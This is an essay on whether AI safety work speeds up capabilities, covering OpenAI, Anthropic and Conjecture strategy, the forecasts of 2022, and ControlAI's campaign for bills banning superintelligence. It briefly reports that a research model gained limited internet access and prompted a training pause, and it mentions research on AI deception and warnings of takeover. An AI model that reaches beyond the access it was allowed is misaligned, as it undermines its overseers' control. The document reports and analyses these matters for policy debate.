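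Christiano still has the better argument about timing. In January 2022, Google researchers published the paper that named the method, and o1 came more than two and a half years later. In the meantime, developers already knew the method but lacked a strong enough underlying model and a way to reward good reasoning at scale. The method's year and a half of obscurity before the paper therefore probably delayed reasoning models by much less than a year and a half.

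The same history gives the overhang argument mixed support. The jump from 12% to 74% was the kind of abrupt change that Christiano feared, and it would probably have been smaller with a weaker model in 2022. But reinforcement learning on chains of thought also gave companies a new way to turn computing power into capabilities. It changed later progress as well as closing the gap, so the commenter's second condition failed.

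### Cautious developers at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic both explained in early 2023 why they were building the kind of system they warned about. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful systems and learn from their use while people and governments adapted. It also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

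The blogger Scott Alexander thought OpenAI was not following its own plan to move gradually. *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (2023) quotes him as saying that this would mean waiting after each release until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could. Instead, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and it planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

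Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives more specific reasons for working at the frontier. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic also thought that if large models were going to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. It acknowledged that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, so it generally did not publish its capabilities work. It had also kept its first Claude model, trained in spring 2022, for safety research until the gap between Claude and public systems had narrowed.

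Christiano thought OpenAI was probably bad for existential safety on balance, although he did not consider the case a "slam dunk". He thought Anthropic also brought AGI closer, but by much less, and had a more credible claim to be safer than the alternatives. He expected its impact to be good, but felt significant unease about its plan and would not have pursued it himself. "Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve" asks how he could hold both views. It argues that a plan that hastens AI and causes such unease should be presumed bad until proven otherwise, and asks the people carrying it out for their reasons. Christiano later became a trustee of the body that Anthropic set up to help choose its board.

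A September 2025 post on LessWrong attacked Anthropic's founders as "moderate accelerationists", beginning with their years at OpenAI. It cited the journalist Karen Hao's reporting that Amodei pushed to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. He wanted OpenAI to get far enough ahead to make its models safe before releasing them. But OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, and the team published a paper that rivals could learn from. The post's author doubted that another company would soon have trained such a large model, because Google's leaders did not commit to a single giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them.

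The post also accused Anthropic of competing on capabilities despite its early caution. In 2023 the company pitched investors a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and in October 2024 it released an agent that could operate a computer. The author admitted that the analysis was one-sided and that none of Anthropic's releases had greatly advanced the state of the art. An Anthropic employee replied that many of the factual claims were wrong. Another commenter argued that if people who worry about AI avoid capabilities work, they mainly leave it to people who don't worry, and any delay is secondary.

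The GPT-3 episode is the strongest evidence in the post, because the plan depended on a lead that Amodei's team could not control. Christiano's favourable verdict on Anthropic is also less convincing now, since the company competes for the most capable model and can hardly have a much smaller effect on the race. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible.

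### How the forecasts of December 2022 have fared

Having cautious developers in front only helps if they slow down when the danger grows. Christiano and Alfour made forecasts about this in their Slack discussion of December 2022. Christiano expected 5–50% of total investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He expected concern to delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median pessimistic scenario. Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, expected alignment to get 1–5% of investment, but he agreed about the delay, largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were both concerned and at the forefront. He thus accepted part of the case for having cautious developers at the frontier.

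The investment forecasts are hard to check because Christiano and Alfour disagreed about what counts as alignment. Christiano predicted that Alfour would say the spending wasn't on real alignment, and Alfour agreed that he would.

The pauses so far have been much shorter than either Christiano or Alfour expected. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Both pauses were at one company, and together they lasted less than a month. The second gives some support to Christiano's view that companies would act on clear warning signs, whereas Alfour expected them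 to dismiss bad behaviour in the laboratory because the systems already in use seemed safe.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI had raised the idea of agreed limits in February 2023, and almost four years later it was still only proposing them.

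Christiano's belief that safety research becomes more productive as AI improves has better evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Nobody could have done this with the models of 2022, so a year of safety work now may well be as productive as several years before ChatGPT. But the team could measure all ten failures, while Alfour was pessimistic about problems too abstract to give such clear feedback. He feared that AI would become dangerous before it could solve them.

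Christiano has become more alarmed. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia (November 2026) reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. He had written in 2023 that faster progress could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very near. If he is right about the next three years, his reasoning now counts against acceleration, because a year lost now is one of the valuable late years and little time remains to regain any of it.

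## The burden of proof, and the authors' move into policy

Guesses about how much safety research speeds up capabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody has the data to show which is right. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Miotti and his co-author respond to this uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants to speed up AI for the sake of safety. They compare acceleration to theft. Most people accept that stealing is sometimes necessary, but want much stronger evidence than usual before excusing it, particularly if the thief profited.

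The comparison with theft is imperfect, because theft wrongs its victim even when it does little damage, while the authors object to acceleration only for its consequences. The evidence needed to justify acceleration should therefore depend on the stakes. If the work would do either L units of harm or G units of good, it is worth doing when the probability of good exceeds L/(L + G). With equal stakes the threshold is 50%. A threshold of 95%, which might count as overwhelming, makes sense only if the possible harm is 19 times the possible benefit. The authors don't estimate this ratio, but argue that people will overestimate the probability of good and that too many of them will act on it.

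### Why the authors expect bad judgement

The authors point out that capabilities work attracts much more venture capital, publications, prestige and excited press coverage than alignment work does. People with so much to gain will find reasons for acceleration sooner than others find reasons against it, so a persuasive argument for acceleration is weak evidence that accelerating is right.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a kind of acceleration is good. If a persuasive case would turn up 90% of the time when it is good and 10% of the time when it is bad, finding one should raise that probability to 50%. But if a well-funded search would produce one 60% of the time even when acceleration is bad, finding one should raise it only to about 14%. This adjustment matters less when readers can check an argument themselves. Christiano's arithmetic about losing a year and regaining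 half is correct whoever benefits from it. His assumption that later years are worth twice as much is harder to check, and wishful thinking could easily affect it.

The authors' other reason is that any one group can advance capabilities without asking the rest. Suppose ten groups are considering a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. To reduce that chance to 10%, each group would need a standard of evidence strict enough to cut its own chance of error to about 1%. A stricter standard need not block many good projects, because only one group has to be convinced. If each group applying it has a 30% chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one will pursue it is still about 97%. Real groups read the same arguments and make many of the same mistakes, so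 the effect is smaller than in this example, but it still supports a stricter standard than each group would choose alone.

### Shah's reply

Shah thought it was "pretty false" that more effort had gone into arguments for acceleration, at least among the safety researchers the essay seemed to address. He could think of a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and a short post by somebody else that argued for it. Arguments for caution included a long essay on slowing AI down and a LessWrong tag on restraining its development. He later added two arguments for acceleration he had overlooked, that geopolitics might get worse and that AGI might help with other dangers, but he still thought caution had received far more attention.

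Shah also disputed the essay's account of incentives, saying he had not seen the pressures it describes at either place where he had done safety research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and DeepMind. He listed others that he thought affected alignment researchers more, including distress at perhaps contributing to the end of humanity and peer pressure to work on safety. The commenter who had worked at OpenAI disagreed, writing that funding and status did favour capabilities work and that it took a lot of willpower to resist the wish to believe that AI was safe. Shah answered that people should find out what motivates others before telling them what to do.

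Miotti replied that alignment researchers are part of the wider world too, since many of them work at companies that build advanced AI, have friends in the industry and care about status. Shah would have accepted a warning that these surroundings could bias researchers towards capabilities. But he thought their own community's arguments influenced them far more than outsiders' arguments did, since they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% while most of the world considered this silly.

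Miotti and Shah could both be right. Miotti had cited tweets by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Shah took them to describe safety-minded people ending up at organisations that think safety is easy, because those are the ones hiring, and he didn't consider this evidence about the quality of arguments. Even so, such hiring could move the field towards acceleration without money or prestige corrupting anyone. It would justify asking who employs the people making an argument, but not requiring that their argument be overwhelming.

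Christiano also wanted people to set out their reasoning instead of "restating the conclusion louder and with stronger moral language". The authors admitted that they debated the arguments for acceleration on equal terms mostly because they expected the community to react badly if they didn't.

### Conjecture's own record

In June 2023 two anonymous researchers published a long critique that came close to holding Conjecture to its own rule. They argued that OpenAI's history should make people expect any for-profit safety company to advance capabilities, and that Conjecture lacked the clear and detailed plan it needed to show it would be different.

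Part of the critics' evidence concerned EleutherAI. Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, had hoped that open models would let more people do safety research, and the critics agreed that some valuable work had used them. But the project's sponsors mostly wanted the models. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, supplied EleutherAI with computing power and then used its models in a paid service. The founder of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server. The critics thought Leahy had added to the race through both EleutherAI and Conjecture, though they considered Conjecture's contribution far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

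The critics also doubted that Conjecture's secrecy would last, partly because Leahy had changed his mind before. In 2021 he had argued for releasing large models, and in July 2022 he published an infohazard policy that the critics considered among the most restrictive at any AI company. Leahy or a majority of the company's owners could reverse the policy. It also divided staff into separate projects and gave only Leahy access to all of them, so employees might not know whether the company was making AI more dangerous. Some readers thought it unfair to criticize Leahy for changing his mind, since he had moved towards more caution.

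The commercial pressure was easier to see, because Conjecture had raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists, and planned to build products on its own language models. Its first product, a transcription tool called Verbalize, came out in early 2023. The critics estimated that about a third of the team worked on products. They predicted that rivals would copy any successful product using better models, and that Conjecture would then have to train more powerful models itself or buy access from the companies it criticised. One reader objected that the critics could not know what the investors had agreed to, but Shah thought it reasonable to assume that venture capitalists want a profit. He also rejected the idea that critics of an organisation need better evidence than people who recommend it.

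Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It said much of the material was outdated or came from confidential discussions, which the critics denied, and it conceded that its research output had been weak. Its main answer was that the critics were blaming the wrong people. It argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, because they wanted to, not because the market forced them. It said anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it. This argument explains Conjecture's priorities but doesn't show that the company's own products were harmless.

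The company's main technical plan was Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, described it as breaking mental work into basic steps, building systems of language models and ordinary software that perform each step perfectly, and combining the steps into larger tasks. Such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would carry out ten simple instructions in order every time. This reliability matters because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps only about 37% of the time.

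But the ability to finish long tasks reliably is also a capability. CoEm would get more useful work out of existing kinds of models, which is how the 2023 essay describes closing an overhang, and Leahy recommended it as "the AI businesses actually want to buy". He reported that Conjecture had built state-of-the-art language models and was already working with its first business customers. The essay opposed speeding up *public* progress, so private models break its rule less clearly than EleutherAI's releases would have. In his account, Leahy doesn't estimate how much CoEm would speed AI up or how much it would reduce the danger, and the infohazard policy kept technical details from outsiders who might have judged these effects themselves. His argument for the work is plausible, but the essay considers that kind of argument insufficient.

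A former intern gave a better defence of CoEm, arguing that Conjecture designed it for a world where governments had already stopped companies from building dangerous systems. In that world, CoEm would not have to compete with cheaper and less safe methods, so its usefulness would not contribute to a race. This made the technical plan depend on a political one. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining Miotti at ControlAI as its US director.

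### From Conjecture to ControlAI

ControlAI's *About Us* lists Miotti as its only founder, while Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* lists Leahy as a co-founder and dates the founding to November 2023. That date is probably slightly late, since Leahy was already working with ControlAI that October, before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Adam Shimi, who had run a research incubator at Conjecture, also joined ControlAI as a policy researcher.

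Neither the essay nor ControlAI's description of its work connects the 2023 argument to the campaign. When Miotti later listed his group's public warnings about extinction, he began with his article for *TIME* and a talk by Leahy to the House of Lords, both in 2023, and left out the essay. The link is an inference, but Conjecture's reply to its critics makes it a reasonable one. A legal ban would also address a problem that the essay raised but couldn't solve, which is that researchers who voluntarily follow a strict standard can't stop those who don't.

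In October 2024 Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan for preventing the development of superintelligence. That month he, Leahy, Alfour, Shimi and Chris Scammell also published *The Compendium*, which explains why they expect the race to AGI to end in extinction. In March 2025 ControlAI published its Direct Institutional Plan, which called for making the case for a ban directly to lawmakers and other officials. Alfour and Leahy testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December 2025, and Miotti did so in March 2026.

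The campaign relies on many meetings. Miotti says the staff who began briefing lawmakers had no political connections and at most a few years' experience in policy. He expects success to compound, because each supporter makes the next meeting easier to arrange, and support in Britain helps staff in Canada, Germany and the United States. In 2026 he said more than 130 lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's campaigns. This shows the method can win statements of concern, but a politician risks much less by signing a statement than by voting for a ban.

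ControlAI has set out what it would do with $50 million a year, but the other side has more. Miotti cites reports that lobbyists in Washington received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that a political fund financed by OpenAI's Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had raised over $125 million to spend against candidates who favour regulation. Not all of the lobbying money opposed regulation, but the figures are good evidence for the essay's claim that more resources go into promoting acceleration in the public debate, a point Shah had already accepted.

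Campaigning also has risks. A reader of the 2023 essay warned that awareness of AI risk had backfired before, when some people who took an interest in the problem ended up speeding up capabilities. Another critic applied the argument about unilateral action to Conjecture itself, which was more pessimistic about the danger than most safety researchers. If its confrontational campaigning discredited the field, everyone in the field would suffer. The comparison is fair for reputational harm, but campaigners have less power to act unilaterally than companies do, because they must persuade a legislature to impose a ban, while a company can train a model without outside agreement.

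Miotti doesn't know whether people should eventually find a way to build superintelligence safely, but he thinks any plan to do so requires a globally enforced ban first. When asked whether a successful coalition might go on to ban other technologies, he agreed that this could happen and would be bad, though better than extinction. He said this risk was one reason ControlAI limited its message to superintelligence.

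### Habryka's charge of deception

Habryka has been ControlAI's most persistent critic on honesty. He accused the group's leaders of being "quite consistently deceptive" and of "strategic conflation" of existential risk, meaning that they blurred it with other issues when it suited them. Miotti called the accusations vague and asked for examples with sources. He also argued that ControlAI was not hiding its real concern, since it had talked about extinction in public for years and lawmakers had signed statements that mentioned it.

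The record supports him on concealment. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens by claiming that AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war and asks visitors to support a ban. Conflation is harder to rule out, because a group can be open about extinction and still win support through other worries. *TIME* once ran an article about Leahy under the headline "Researcher: To Stop AI Killing Us, First Regulate Deepfakes". Many people want rules on faked videos and have no opinion about superintelligence. But that headline put the larger aim first, so it is poor evidence of deception.

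### The bills to ban superintelligence

The British campaign reached Parliament before there was a bill. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But in July, a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a bill to make regulation favour growth, and pointed to work on safeguards by Britain's AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

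On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. ControlAI wrote the bill, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported. The draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also create powers to monitor and control AI development. ControlAI also wants a treaty because a British ban could not stop work in California or China.

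Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on the bill, for 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time. The bill probably helps ControlAI mainly by making politicians take a position.

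US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. ControlAI says it has drafted legislation for the US as well as Britain, but it is unclear whether Sanders and Casar used its text. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need approval before deploying advanced systems, so the law would place the burden of proof on them. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill's supporters included staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

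The bill's definition of superintelligence may cause as much trouble as its politics. It covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued in November that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. What the bill covers depends largely on whether a system has to exceed people at everything or only at some things, since computers have long been better than people at chess. The wording about destroying humanity is narrower, but a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had seen it do so.
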